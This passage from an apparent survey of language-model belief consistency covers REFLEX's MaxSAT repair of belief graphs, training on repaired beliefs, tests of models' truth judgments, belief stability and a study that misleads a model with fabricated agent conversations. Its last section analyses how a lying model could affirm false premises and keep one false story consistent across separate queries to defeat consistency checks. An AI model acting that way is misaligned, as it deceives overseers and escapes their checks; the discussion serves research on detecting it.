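- "spiders do not give live birth": true, 0.9
- "mammals give live birth": true, 0.9
- "a giraffe is a mammal": true, 0.95

The rule that the last two statements establish the giraffe answer has a weight of 0.9. The rule about the spider statement and its negation has a weight of 1, as does the constraint against two right answers.

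| Change to the labels | Overturned labels | Broken rules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "giraffes give live birth" becomes false | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| "spiders do not give live birth" becomes false | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| "spiders give live birth" becomes false | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The solver rejects the spider answer, although the model was more confident in it than in the giraffe answer. Rejecting the negation of the spider answer instead would leave two answers marked as right. Rejecting the giraffe answer would break the rule that supports it and leave the contradiction about spiders unresolved.

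A false argument can change this result. In the published version of the graph, the model also wrote that a spider is a rodent and that rodents give live birth. Suppose the model affirmed both premises and the inference, and its lowest confidence among the three was 0.8. Overturning the spider answer would then carry a penalty of 1.6, because the solver would also have to reject part of that argument. This is still the repair with the lowest penalty. But if the model's confidence in "spiders do not give live birth" were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the solver would deny that statement for a total penalty of 1.5, and REFLEX would affirm both answers. The researchers' scoring gives half a point for this.

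The costs also give each set of labels a probability proportional to e^(−total cost). In the original example, the chosen labels are about three times as probable as those that mark the negation false instead (e^1.1 ≈ 3.0). This preference is only moderate, but REFLEX outputs the best set of labels without indicating how close the alternatives were.

### Deleting rules and setting weights

Sometimes the solver gets the lowest total penalty by breaking a rule. In one example, the model generated a rule that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in the claim about moving, 0.8 in the claim that breathing is a kind of movement, and 0.95 that the conclusion is false. If the rule has a weight of 0.4, the solver breaks it and keeps all three labels. REFLEX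 then deletes the rule, as it does every rule that conflicts with the final labels. If the weight were 0.9, the solver would instead label as false the claim that breathing is a kind of movement.

The weights therefore matter a great deal. To get them, REFLEX rescales each raw score c as follows:

weight = t × e^(k(c − 1))

For statements, k is 9 and t is 1, so a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.41. For inferences, k is 36 and t is 1.02, so a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.03. An inference therefore hardly counts unless the model is almost certain of it. The negation rules have a weight of 1.1 and the constraint against two right answers has a weight of 0.98, close to the values of 1 in the example. Kassner and colleagues tuned these and other settings, nine in all, on the development part of EntailmentBank.

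One setting seems to work against the system's purpose. REFLEX ignores a negation rule if the model's scores for a statement and its negation differ by 0.3 or less, because such a small difference suggests that the model is uncertain. But a model that firmly affirms both also gives them similar scores, so the setting may remove the rule where the contradiction is plainest. In the example, it would remove the rule about spiders. The solver would still overturn the spider answer, but only because of the constraint on the options. The penalty would be 0.8, compared with 1.0 for changing nothing and 1.6 for overturning the giraffe answer.

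### How much more consistent the beliefs become

Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as they did for BeliefBank, by the share of rules that hold, counting only rules whose premises the system affirms. They tested REFLEX on 339 questions from EntailmentBank, 500 from OpenBookQA and 784 from QuaRTz. As a baseline, they had Entailer's model choose the option it scored highest.

| | Consistency, model alone (%) | Consistency, REFLEX (%) | Accuracy, model alone (%) | Accuracy, REFLEX (%) |
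|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

The share of broken rules fell by about two-thirds to three-quarters. This gain is partly built in, because each rule counted as broken also adds to the total penalty that the solver minimises, so lowering the penalty will usually raise the consistency score. The solver can even raise the score by labelling a true premise false, because the rule is then no longer counted. After REFLEX deletes the rules that still conflict with the labels, the remaining graph is fully consistent by construction. The scores are below 100% because they cover all the rules in the original graph, including those later deleted.

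A more informative measure would be how much of the model's confidence the solver had to override. *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* proposes a similar measure, the "coherence gap", which is how much of the model's preference among answers a system gives up to make them consistent. Two equally consistent systems could have very different gaps.

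To find out which rules mattered, Kassner and colleagues hid one kind at a time from the solver and measured consistency on EntailmentBank's development questions:

| Rules available to the solver | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 87.5 |
| All | 96.1 |
| All except the inferences the model wrote | 93.8 |
| All except the negation rules | 90.4 |
| All except the constraint on the options | 95.8 |

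The negation rules contributed the most to the gain in consistency. The inferences that the model wrote require most of the work, but consistency rose by 6.3 points without them, compared with 8.6 points with them. Those inferences may be more useful as explanations than for finding contradictions.

### Why accuracy barely changes

The accuracy changes add up to a net gain of about five questions out of 1,623. Accuracy rose more on the development questions, from 78.6% to 81.8%, but the researchers tuned the settings on those questions. They describe the result as improving consistency without harming accuracy, which is fair. A solver that overturns labels across a large graph could easily have made the answers worse.

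Some repairs do improve an answer. In the ice and puddle example, the model also labeled as false the statement that heating ice will not leave a puddle. Changing one label resolved both conflicts and gave the right answer. In another case, the model correctly labeled as false the statement that a glass marble would float. This conflicted with its other beliefs, and the solver overturned the weakest of them, which was false. Kassner and colleagues don't report how often such repairs occurred.

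They did examine 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong, and give approximate shares for the causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A missing rule | 30% | REFLEX answered that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung, because no rule covered living with the other one |
| A false belief that survived | 30% | River deltas always provide fresh water |
| A bad rule that survived | 10% | Spiders catch prey with trickery, because some animals do and a spider is an animal |
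| An ambiguous statement | 10% | Mountain glaciers cannot "always" provide fresh water, because they will not always exist |
| More than one valid answer | 10% | Either oxygen or water could fill a beach ball |

Better weights would not fix the missing rules, because the solver can only compare what is in the graph. Even a graph with hundreds of nodes may omit the fact that decides the question.

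The University of Rochester's *Summary of “Language Models with Rationality” (REFLEX system)* (2023), a set of lecture slides, praises the gain in consistency but objects that the model's rules are too imprecise for reliable reasoning. For example, "Heating ice will leave a puddle" is false of dry ice and of ice cubes in a drink. The slides also point out that REFLEX relies on exactly one option being correct. This constraint hardly affected consistency in the experiment, but its effect on accuracy is unknown. In the spider example, if the negation rule is missing, only this constraint penalises accepting both animals as answers. An open question provides no such constraint unless the system first generates competing answers.

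Other work has found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested a method that adjusts a model's forecasts to remove contradictions that someone could exploit by betting against them. The forecasts became more consistent on the kind of check used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

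*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found that repairing the graph of a model's answers recovered the correct relations among objects when errors were sparse. The tasks involved 11 to 51 objects, and even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were not fully consistent on them. Such tasks have exact rules and many overlapping answers, so a lone error stands out. A model's errors about spiders are more likely to come in groups, and the rules that connect its beliefs about them are looser.

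### Whose beliefs the graph contains

As in BeliefBank, the repair doesn't change the model, so the model will still rate "spiders give live birth" as true. The next question about spiders will produce a new graph with the same mistake, and whether the solver corrects it depends on what else the graph contains. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across many questions or using the repairs to update the model, but they did neither.

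REFLEX's proofs are therefore weaker evidence about the model than Entailer's are. A REFLEX proof can include a premise that the model denied and the solver changed to true, so it may not be truthful in the sense these papers use. The proof shows what the combined system accepts, and a reader would also need the original labels to learn what the model believes.

The proof also leaves out part of the reason for the answer. Kassner and colleagues call the final graph a faithful explanation because the system's answer comes from it. But the solver chose the labels by weighing everything in the original graph, including rules that REFLEX then deleted. Someone who saw only the final graph wouldn't know that the model had affirmed the spider answer with more confidence, or how strong the opposing evidence was.

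### Training the model on its repaired beliefs

In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) trained the model itself on the repaired beliefs. They prompted Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, to write claims and statements that each claim implied or contradicted. The model scored every statement as true or false. For each claim, the system chose the most probable labels that were consistent with these implications and contradictions, and the researchers trained the model on the labelled statements. Unlike REFLEX, this method does not allow any of these rules to be broken, although the model can first be used to check each rule and remove doubtful ones.

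They tested the model on CREAK, the true-or-false questions that Jung and colleagues had used for maieutic prompting:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 71.7 |
| Build and repair a graph for each test question, without training | 77.7 |
| Train on the model's own claims, without the further statements | 80.0 |
| Train on the claims and further statements, without repair | 77.5 |
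| Train on the repaired claims and statements | 83.5 |

Building a graph for each question, the method most like REFLEX, raised accuracy by six points here, possibly because Llama 2, unlike Entailer's model, had no special training in judging statements and so had more room to improve. Training on repaired statements raised accuracy more, using only 586 statements, compared with 14,342 in the graphs for the test questions. When the researchers also let the method generate training statements from the test questions, without their answers, accuracy reached 85.5%.

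The benefit of the logic is less certain than the benefit of the training. Scores for training on the model's claims alone and on the full repaired set varied by several points between runs, and the difference between them was not significant. The logic also added little in a test with 250 pairs of similar claims, such as that the actress Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. The model called both claims true for 34.4% of pairs before training, 20.4% after training on its own claims alone, and 19.2% after the full method.

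Training makes bad repairs permanent as well as good ones. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) targets training more narrowly by identifying the beliefs a model relied on for a wrong answer, then training the model to use those beliefs less and true beliefs more.

### Replacing penalties with probabilities

Hou and colleagues kept the graph but replaced the solver with a calculation of how likely each statement is to be true. They measured how often a model gives high or low scores to statements known to be true or false. In their data, 65% of true statements and 32% of false ones scored at least 0.9. If a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, a score of 0.95 therefore makes it only 67% likely to be true (0.65 / (0.65 + 0.32)).

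The method can also use evidence that a MaxSAT solver would not use. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.1 to the true statement that a star's temperature depends on its mass and energy. By Hou and colleagues' figures, the statement then has a 29% chance of being true. Suppose the model also gives 0.95 to a consequence of the statement and 0.1 to a claim that contradicts it. The researchers assume that if the original statement is false, each of the others is as likely to be true as false. The chance that the original is true then rises to 43%, and another consequence with a score of 0.95 would raise it to 51%. A solver would change nothing here, because a false statement can have true consequences without breaking any rule.

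They used the method to detect false statements in text written by language models. On science texts, GPT-3.5's direct scores ranked a false statement as more doubtful than a true one 75.5% of the time, and the graph raised this to 79.1%. A stricter measure of how well a method picks out the false statements, which are a minority, rose from 37.2 to 52.3. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, the same measures rose from 76.1% to 77.8% and from 38.2 to 48.2. But on biographies, GPT-3.5 did better with a simpler method that samples more responses and checks whether they agree.

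Arguments were not the main source of the benefit on the science texts. When the graph contained only premises for and against each statement, as in maieutic prompting, the ranking score was 70.2%, lower than without a graph. Only asking the model for alternatives to a key detail, such as the freezing point in a claim about water, gave 77.4%. The best result came from combining the premises with these alternatives and splitting long claims into parts.

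### Conflicts among several statements

Systems that compare statements in pairs can miss a conflict among three. For example, any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three: a penny is made of copper, a magnet does not attract copper, and a magnet attracts a penny. REFLEX can represent such a conflict only if the model writes a rule that connects the statements. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) avoids written rules by prompting a model to judge whether a whole group of claims can be true together.

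If the model answers no, their system splits the group and tests the parts to find a smallest set that conflicts. It keeps some claims as background while it tests others, since a conflict may involve claims from both halves. If the model judges each group correctly, the number of questions needed to find a conflict among k of n claims grows roughly with k × log n. The system then deletes as few claims as it can to break all the conflicts it has found. This method preserved substantially more valid claims than asking the model to judge the whole set at once.

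But deleting the fewest claims doesn't reliably remove the false one. Removing any one of the three claims about the penny would restore consistency, and without confidences the system has no basis for choosing among them. A weighted solver uses the confidences as evidence, though they may be unreliable.

Newer models still contradict themselves even when the rules are explicit. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models 390 case files, such as a meeting schedule with limits on room capacity, and about five related questions on each. For each question, the model had to say whether a statement followed from the file, contradicted it or was undecided. Their system translated each answer into logic, and a solver checked whether it fitted the file and the earlier answers. If it did not, the system showed the model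 the conflicting answers and asked for a revision. After two failed attempts, the system changed the answer to "unknown", which can't contradict anything.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Sets of answers without contradictions (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 56 | 80 |
| Chain of thought | 60 | 84 |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 63 | 86 |
| Solver, without revision by the model | 88 | 82 |
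| Solver and revision | 94 | 85 |

Four other models showed the same pattern: 46% to 55% of their sets were free of contradictions at first, and 88% to 92% were after revision. As with REFLEX, the solver enforces much of the consistency being measured. Salla and colleagues found that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so answering "unknown" more often explains little of the improvement.

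The rules in this test came from the case files, so the result shows how well models follow given information rather than whether their own beliefs agree. Accuracy was still lower than consistency. If DeepSeek-R1's errors had been independent, then at 85% accuracy only about 44% of its five-answer sets would have been entirely right, and about half of all sets would have been consistent but contained at least one wrong answer.

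## How far a model's yes can be trusted: tests of its truth judgments

Entailer filters premises by asking a model whether each one is true, and REFLEX passes the same kind of judgment to a solver. A short calculation shows how much such a filter could achieve. Suppose that 70% of the premises a model writes are true, and that the model affirms 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Out of 100 premises, it affirms 63 true ones and 6 false ones, so the chance that an affirmed premise is true is:

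0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91

The filter removes 24 of the 30 false premises, but it also removes seven true ones. A proof needs all its premises to be true, and if the errors were independent, three affirmed premises would all be true only about 76% of the time.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because the same model writes and judges the premises. A model that treats pennies as magnetic is more likely both to write "a penny is made of magnetic metal" and to affirm it. The model might affirm 20% of false statements from elsewhere but a larger share of its own. If it affirmed 60% of the false premises it wrote, the chance that an affirmed premise is true would fall to 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 0.78.

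Searching for the best proof makes the problem worse. A valid argument for a wrong answer must have at least one false premise. Suppose the model writes six arguments for a wrong answer, each with one true premise and one false one. At the original rates, each argument has a 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 chance of passing. If the judgments are independent, the chance that at least one of the six passes is 1 − 0.82⁶ ≈ 0.70. A system that keeps the highest-scoring argument will tend to pick the one whose false premise the model overrates most.

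### When the writer is also the judge

Early tests of self-assessment were encouraging. Researchers at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. They also had models answer open questions and then estimate the probability that their own answers were true, which is close to what Entailer does with premises. The estimates were better when the researchers showed a model several of its own attempts before it judged one.

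Calibration is an average over a whole set of statements, so it gives little protection when a system selects particular statements from that set. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 statements a score of 0.9, about 100 of them are false. A system searching for proofs of wrong answers will use those 100 far more often than it would if it picked statements at random.

A model can also reject its own answer. In 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often this happens. For factual questions, such as Bruce Willis's real first name, they asked a model for one correct answer and one misleading answer, then showed it both in random order and asked it to choose the correct one. They used this test because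 a model that always said yes would have looked perfectly consistent if asked only whether its answer was correct.

GPT-4 chose the answer it had offered as correct 95.3% of the time. It was less consistent on arithmetic (75.6%) and on puzzles where it had to change one number in a sum to reach a new total (62.0%). When it wrote in the voice of an assigned character and then had to identify that character, it did little better than chance (52.0% against 50%). Its average across these tasks and one on writing style was 75.8%.

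The high score shows that GPT-4 seldom contradicted itself about facts, but also that it seldom corrected itself, which is a drawback in a system that checks factual premises. When it judged its first choices on the factual questions, it rejected fewer than 5% of them, so it can't have caught errors on more than that. Arithmetic leaves more room for self-correction because checking a sum is a different task from producing it. Checking a factual claim such as "a penny is made of magnetic metal" mostly means drawing on the same stored knowledge again.

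*BaRDa*, Clark and colleagues' dataset of inferences, gives a rough idea of the error rates for single statements. It labels 9,000 statements as true or false and separately labels whether the inferences that use them are valid, so a model's knowledge and reasoning get separate scores. GPT-4 judged 87.1% of the statements correctly. About 74% of the statements are true, and a judge with the error rates in the opening calculation would have scored 87.4% on the same mixture. Those rates are plausible for GPT-4, but the statements came from people, Entailer and GPT-3, not from GPT-4 itself.

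The same mixture inflates the scores of weak models. Curie, a small version of GPT-3, scored 74.1%, which is no better than answering yes to everything. It answered yes, for example, to the claim that all solids float on water. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors reflect doubtful labels. For example, annotators marked as true the claim that losing weight will make you happier, and GPT-4 rejected it. Other errors are real, such as rejecting the claim that humans have hearts.

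### The wording of the question

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence bias. A model with the same habit would be a poor filter for premises because it would approve false ones. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence is a definition or whether a contract clause is of a certain type. Braun asked each question with a neutral wording that offered two options, and with other wordings that asked whether the first option was right, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it.

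The models did not lean towards agreement. The table gives the percentage of the 3,394 English questions on which each model rejected the first option. In the last column, rejecting it means answering "yes".

| Model | Choice of two options | "Is it …?" | "Do you agree …?" | "Do you disagree …?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 41 | 33 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20 | 62 | 58 | 78 |
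| Gemma 2 27B | 12 | 29 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 63 | 62 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 58 | 57 |

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The first three columns fit this conclusion, but the last does not. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the first option, so a preference for "no" should have made rejections rarer than under the neutral wording. Instead, rejections were more common for all five models. The counts look more like a bias against the statement itself, perhaps combined with confusion about the word "disagree". The neutral wording also always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option could explain part of the difference.

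Asking a model "Is this true?" will probably lead a system to discard more premises than offering a choice between "true" and "false", but the premises it keeps are not necessarily more reliable. When Braun switched GPT-4o from the neutral wording to a plain yes-or-no question, correct rejections rose by 48% and mistaken ones by 29%. For Gemma 2, correct rejections rose by 117% and mistaken ones by 330%.

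The lean appeared only in English, with no clear pattern in German or Polish, and the tests used only legal texts. It also varies by model. Macaw, the model in BeliefBank, had the opposite fault and affirmed nearly every true statement but also many false ones. Anyone relying on a model's "yes" has to measure the lean for that model and that wording.

### Whether an answer survives misleading context

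A model might give the same answer every time and still abandon it easily. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They asked each question again after a fabricated conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after the other agents named him.

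Repeating a question is therefore a weak test of how firmly a model holds an answer. Xu and colleagues suggest looking at what else the model gets right. For each question, they wrote about eight related ones about the correct answer, such as yes-or-no questions about a person's profession or the consequences of a fact. They asked each related question ten times and combined the results into a neighbour-consistency score:

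score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. The exponent turns the product into a geometric mean, so a question doesn't get a lower score just for having more related questions. Suppose the model always gets the original question right and gets four related ones right with frequencies of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The product of these four is 0.216, and its fourth root gives a score of 0.68. Their ordinary average would be 0.75. The geometric mean penalises low frequencies more heavily, and a single related question that the model never answers correctly makes the score zero.

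Xu and colleagues tested four models with 30 to 32 billion parameters. Among questions that a model had answered correctly every time, they compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. When a simulated discussion among other agents pointed towards a wrong answer, accuracy fell to between 81% and 88% on the high-scoring questions and to between 71% and 77% on the low-scoring ones. The gap was 10 to 12 points for every model. When the other agents all agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen3-30B still scored 81% on the high group and 62% on the low group, so the drop to 33.8% in the first experiment seems unusually severe.

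The high-scoring facts were also better known. When Xu and colleagues had another model rate each fact's popularity from 1 to 10, the median was about 7 for the high group and 4 for the low group. The related answers may therefore indicate how familiar a model is with a topic rather than directly support the original answer, though the score predicts which answers will hold up in either case.

A proof-building system could not calculate this score, because doing so requires the correct answers to all the related questions. It could only check whether the model's related answers are consistent with each other, as REFLEX does, and false answers can also be consistent.

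Asking the model to think again is easier. On the low-scoring questions, prompting Qwen3-30B to reconsider its first reply raised its accuracy in the simulated discussions from 71% to 84%. Reasoning before the first reply made almost no difference in those discussions, but it lowered accuracy on the same questions from 75% to 59% when the misleading text came from a named source, such as a blog or an academic paper.

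Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define stability without reference to the right answer. They start from an idea in the philosophy of belief, that a stable belief should remain probable in the light of anything else the believer considers possible. For a statement P that the model believes:

stability of P = share of the other statements x that the model does not reject for which Pr(P | x) > t

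Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the model's threshold for belief. Suppose a model believes that Oslo is in Norway and doesn't reject 20 other statements about cities. If the probability that Oslo is in Norway stays above the threshold given each of 17 of these statements, but not given any of the other three, the belief's stability is 0.85. One of the three might be "Oslo is in Sweden", if the model hasn't ruled that out.

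The researchers get these probabilities from a probe rather than by asking the model. The probe is a small classifier trained to label statements as true, false or neither from the model's internal activity. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe labels true. For Pr(P | x), they apply a similar probe to the sentence "Given x, P".

Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A statement's own probability explained less than half of the variation in stability, so stability provides information that ordinary confidence does not. But the measure weights every other statement equally, and most are unrelated to P, so some of the measured instability may come from the probe reacting to irrelevant text.

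To see whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each was true, then challenged its answer three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, confidence in the less stable beliefs moved more on average. The differences were small, with medians of one to three percentage points, and in 24 combinations the 95% confidence interval included zero. Stability may be useful for comparing large groups of beliefs, but it is too imprecise for deciding whether a single premise belongs in a proof.

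Dies and colleagues also point out that a false belief can be highly stable if the model resists all evidence against it. A filter that kept only statements the model stably affirms would keep such errors and discard true statements about obscure subjects.

### Negation, implication and probability

Checking whether a model's judgments are logically consistent can show that they are unreliable, even when the right answers are unknown. If a model assigns a statement a probability of 0.8, it should assign the negation 0.2. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this on 160 items, each a short text with three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. In one set, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it was correct, whether it was not correct, and whether one of the other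 two was correct.

The tests used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The first score was the probability that the model's reply would begin with "yes" rather than "no", the kind of score Entailer uses. The probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.29 on average. Of 480 such pairs, the model answered "no" to both statements in 196 and "yes" to both in only four.

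When the label in question meant that one sentence follows from another, the model's average probability was 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it did not. These add up to 0.53, when they should add up to 1. The model underrated the second claim even more when it was worded as "one of the other two labels applies", so the word "not" was not the main cause. Even where the model was most confident about the first statement in a pair, the total was off by 0.27.

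When the researchers asked Qwen3.8-27B to write out its probabilities as numbers, the pairs were off by only 0.12, and the errors went the other way, with the model affirming both statements in 47 pairs and denying both in ten. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from how a system extracts a judgment rather than from what the model has worked out about the text. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, was off by only 0.06, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

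These items test how well a model reads a given text, so the figures may not carry over to statements about the world. But a model that underrates negative statements might reject a premise the penny proof needs, that a magnet cannot attract copper. Maieutic prompting's negation test would detect when a model denies both a statement and its negation, but it would then discard the true one along with the false one.

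Other ways of reading a model's probabilities give different results. Dies and colleagues compared each belief's probability with its probability given another statement. At most 0.21% of these comparisons satisfied their consistency rules exactly, but most needed only small corrections, typically about 1.5 percentage points for cities and five or six for medicines and definitions. Richardson and colleagues, who used next-word probabilities, found much worse results for pairs such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France", of which only one should be plausible. The largest Gemma 3 model they tested did better than chance on 24% of such pairs and the largest Qwen3 model on 13%. Those models had not been trained to answer questions, so these results are better evidence of how they predict text than of how a chatbot would answer.

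A model can pass tests of implication by affirming nearly everything, as Llama 2 did after training on implications alone. In *BaRDa*, when Curie accepted an inference's premises and its validity, it also affirmed the conclusion 98.1% of the time. GPT-4 did so 93.1% of the time, although it judged both facts and inferences far more accurately. Curie accepted the premises, the inference and the conclusion in 2,598 of the 3,000 examples, but all three were correct in only 1,178.

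### What it takes to call an affirmation a belief

When people assert something, they imply that they believe it, so it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to this puzzle in 1942. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models recognise the absurdity when a speaker named Robin makes such a statement.

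Like people, most of the models judged Robin's statement to make less sense than an ordinary sentence and more sense than an outright contradiction. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, which doesn't imply believing it, their acceptance of the statement rose by 40 points without reasoning and by 53 points with it.

The models were less consistent when Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations could have led to a sentence like Moore's. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes it isn't. Most models predicted that Robin would call it unsafe and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that". But when given that sentence, many named this situation as a likely source. Their written reasoning suggests they were recalling a rule about the paradox instead of thinking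 about the speaker. In the tests of whether the sentence made sense, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning.

So a model can know that assertions imply belief without applying this consistently to a speaker. Because the study concerns Robin's assertions rather than the model's own, it doesn't settle whether a model's "yes" reflects a belief. A model may also say yes to something it takes to be false.

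The working definition of belief as affirmation avoids this question. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a more demanding standard in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They ask whether something inside a model, such as a pattern of activity that a probe can read, plays the role of a belief. Their standard has four requirements, which a model can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

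Accuracy means that the pattern should usually match the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. A match on known facts isn't enough, because other properties correlate with truth on such questions. For example, a pattern might track whether most people in the West believe a statement, or whether it is easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

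Coherence means that the beliefs should be roughly consistent, should not change when a sentence is reworded, and should extend to combinations of statements. If a method can detect the beliefs that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, it should also work for the claim that both are true. Testing coherence doesn't require knowing the right answers. The number of stars in the Milky Way must be odd or even, so a coherent model should give the two possibilities probabilities that add up to 1. But a method that detects whether a statement is widely believed can also pass such tests, so coherence is not enough either.

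Uniformity means the same pattern should represent truth in every subject, whether the statement is about cities or numbers. Use means the model should rely on the pattern to produce its output. A pattern that a probe can read but that doesn't affect the output would not be a belief in any useful sense.

These requirements are about a model's internals, but they can also be used to judge its "yes" answers. GPT-4 does fairly well on accuracy, at least for simple science. Coherence is weaker and depends on how the question is asked, as the results for Qwen3.8-27B show. Uniformity is doubtful, since GPT-4 agreed with its own factual answers far more often than with its own arithmetic. The evidence on use is mixed. The capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested made decisions that fitted their stated probabilities, but some models trained on false claims relied on those claims in one task and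 rejected them in another.

When a capable model affirms a well-known fact, its affirmation can meet enough of this standard to be called a belief. The case is weaker for the systems of 2021 to 2023, because their builders measured how accurate and consistent the model's judgments were, but not whether it relied on the same statements in other tasks.

### Checks that a proof-building system could add

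The tests suggest several ways to question a premise more thoroughly before accepting it:

| Added check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the negation too | A tendency to affirm everything | False statements the model holds consistently |
| Offer "true" and "false" as options, in both orders | Answers that depend on the form of the question | The same |
| Show the premise alongside alternatives the model has written | Details that seem right only in isolation | Errors that every alternative shares |
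| Challenge the answer or add contrary text | Weakly held affirmations | Errors the model defends |
| Ask a different model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors that both models learned |

All but the last of these ask the same model more questions, which limits how much they can achieve. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the one in the opening calculation. If its errors were independent of the first check's, 98% of the premises that passed both would be true, although the two checks together would discard 19% of all true premises. But a model that has affirmed a false premise once will probably affirm it again. If the second check passed 95% of the remaining true premises and 80% of the remaining false ones, the share of true premises would rise only from 91% to 93%.

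The challenge would also discard many true premises about obscure subjects, because models give those up most easily. A proof about a rare disease, for example, might lose a fact it needs.

A different model can check the premises more independently. If Claude vets premises that GPT-4 wrote, a reader may have better reason to think they are true, but the proof no longer shows what GPT-4 believes unless GPT-4 affirms them too.

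None of these checks measures how often the surviving premises are false. To measure that, people need to examine a sample of affirmed premises from the proofs the system chose after searching and scoring. If 91% of the premises are true, a sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about four percentage points. The sample should include proofs of wrong answers, which the evaluation of Entailer's premises left out. The result would replace the guesses in the opening calculation with a measurement, though only for that model, wording and kind of question.

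## Whether lying shows up as inconsistency: tests on models that say what they do not believe

In the calculations about false premises, a wrong "yes" counted as a mistake, but a model might also affirm a premise it believes is false. Proofs seem to offer some protection against this because they put the lie in a separate sentence, which a system can question in many different ways.

### From checkable premises to honesty

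The hope that such questions would expose a lying model rests on an argument with four steps:

1. If a false conclusion follows from its premises, at least one premise is false.
2. A model that knows this premise is false must affirm it anyway, or the system will discard the proof.
3. The false answer commits the model to others. If it says that a penny is made of steel, it should also say that a penny contains iron.
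4. If the system asks enough such questions in separate calls, some of the answers should conflict.

The first step covers only valid arguments. Entailer and REFLEX also rely on the model to judge inferences, so a dishonest model could write true premises and then approve a bad inference from them.

The last step assumes that the model answers honestly in at least some of the calls, that it cannot keep up one false story across all of them, and that the questions cover whatever it is concealing.

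A model may well be able to keep up a false story across separate calls, because the same model answers all of them. If it can follow the rule "answer as if pennies were made of steel" in one call, it can follow it in the next. Police question suspects in separate rooms because people who can't talk to each other have trouble inventing matching details, but separate calls don't isolate a model in this way.

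| Statement | What the model believes | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steel contains iron | true | true |
| A penny is made of steel | false | true |
| A penny contains iron | false | true |
| A magnet attracts a penny | false | true |
| A penny is made of copper | true | false |

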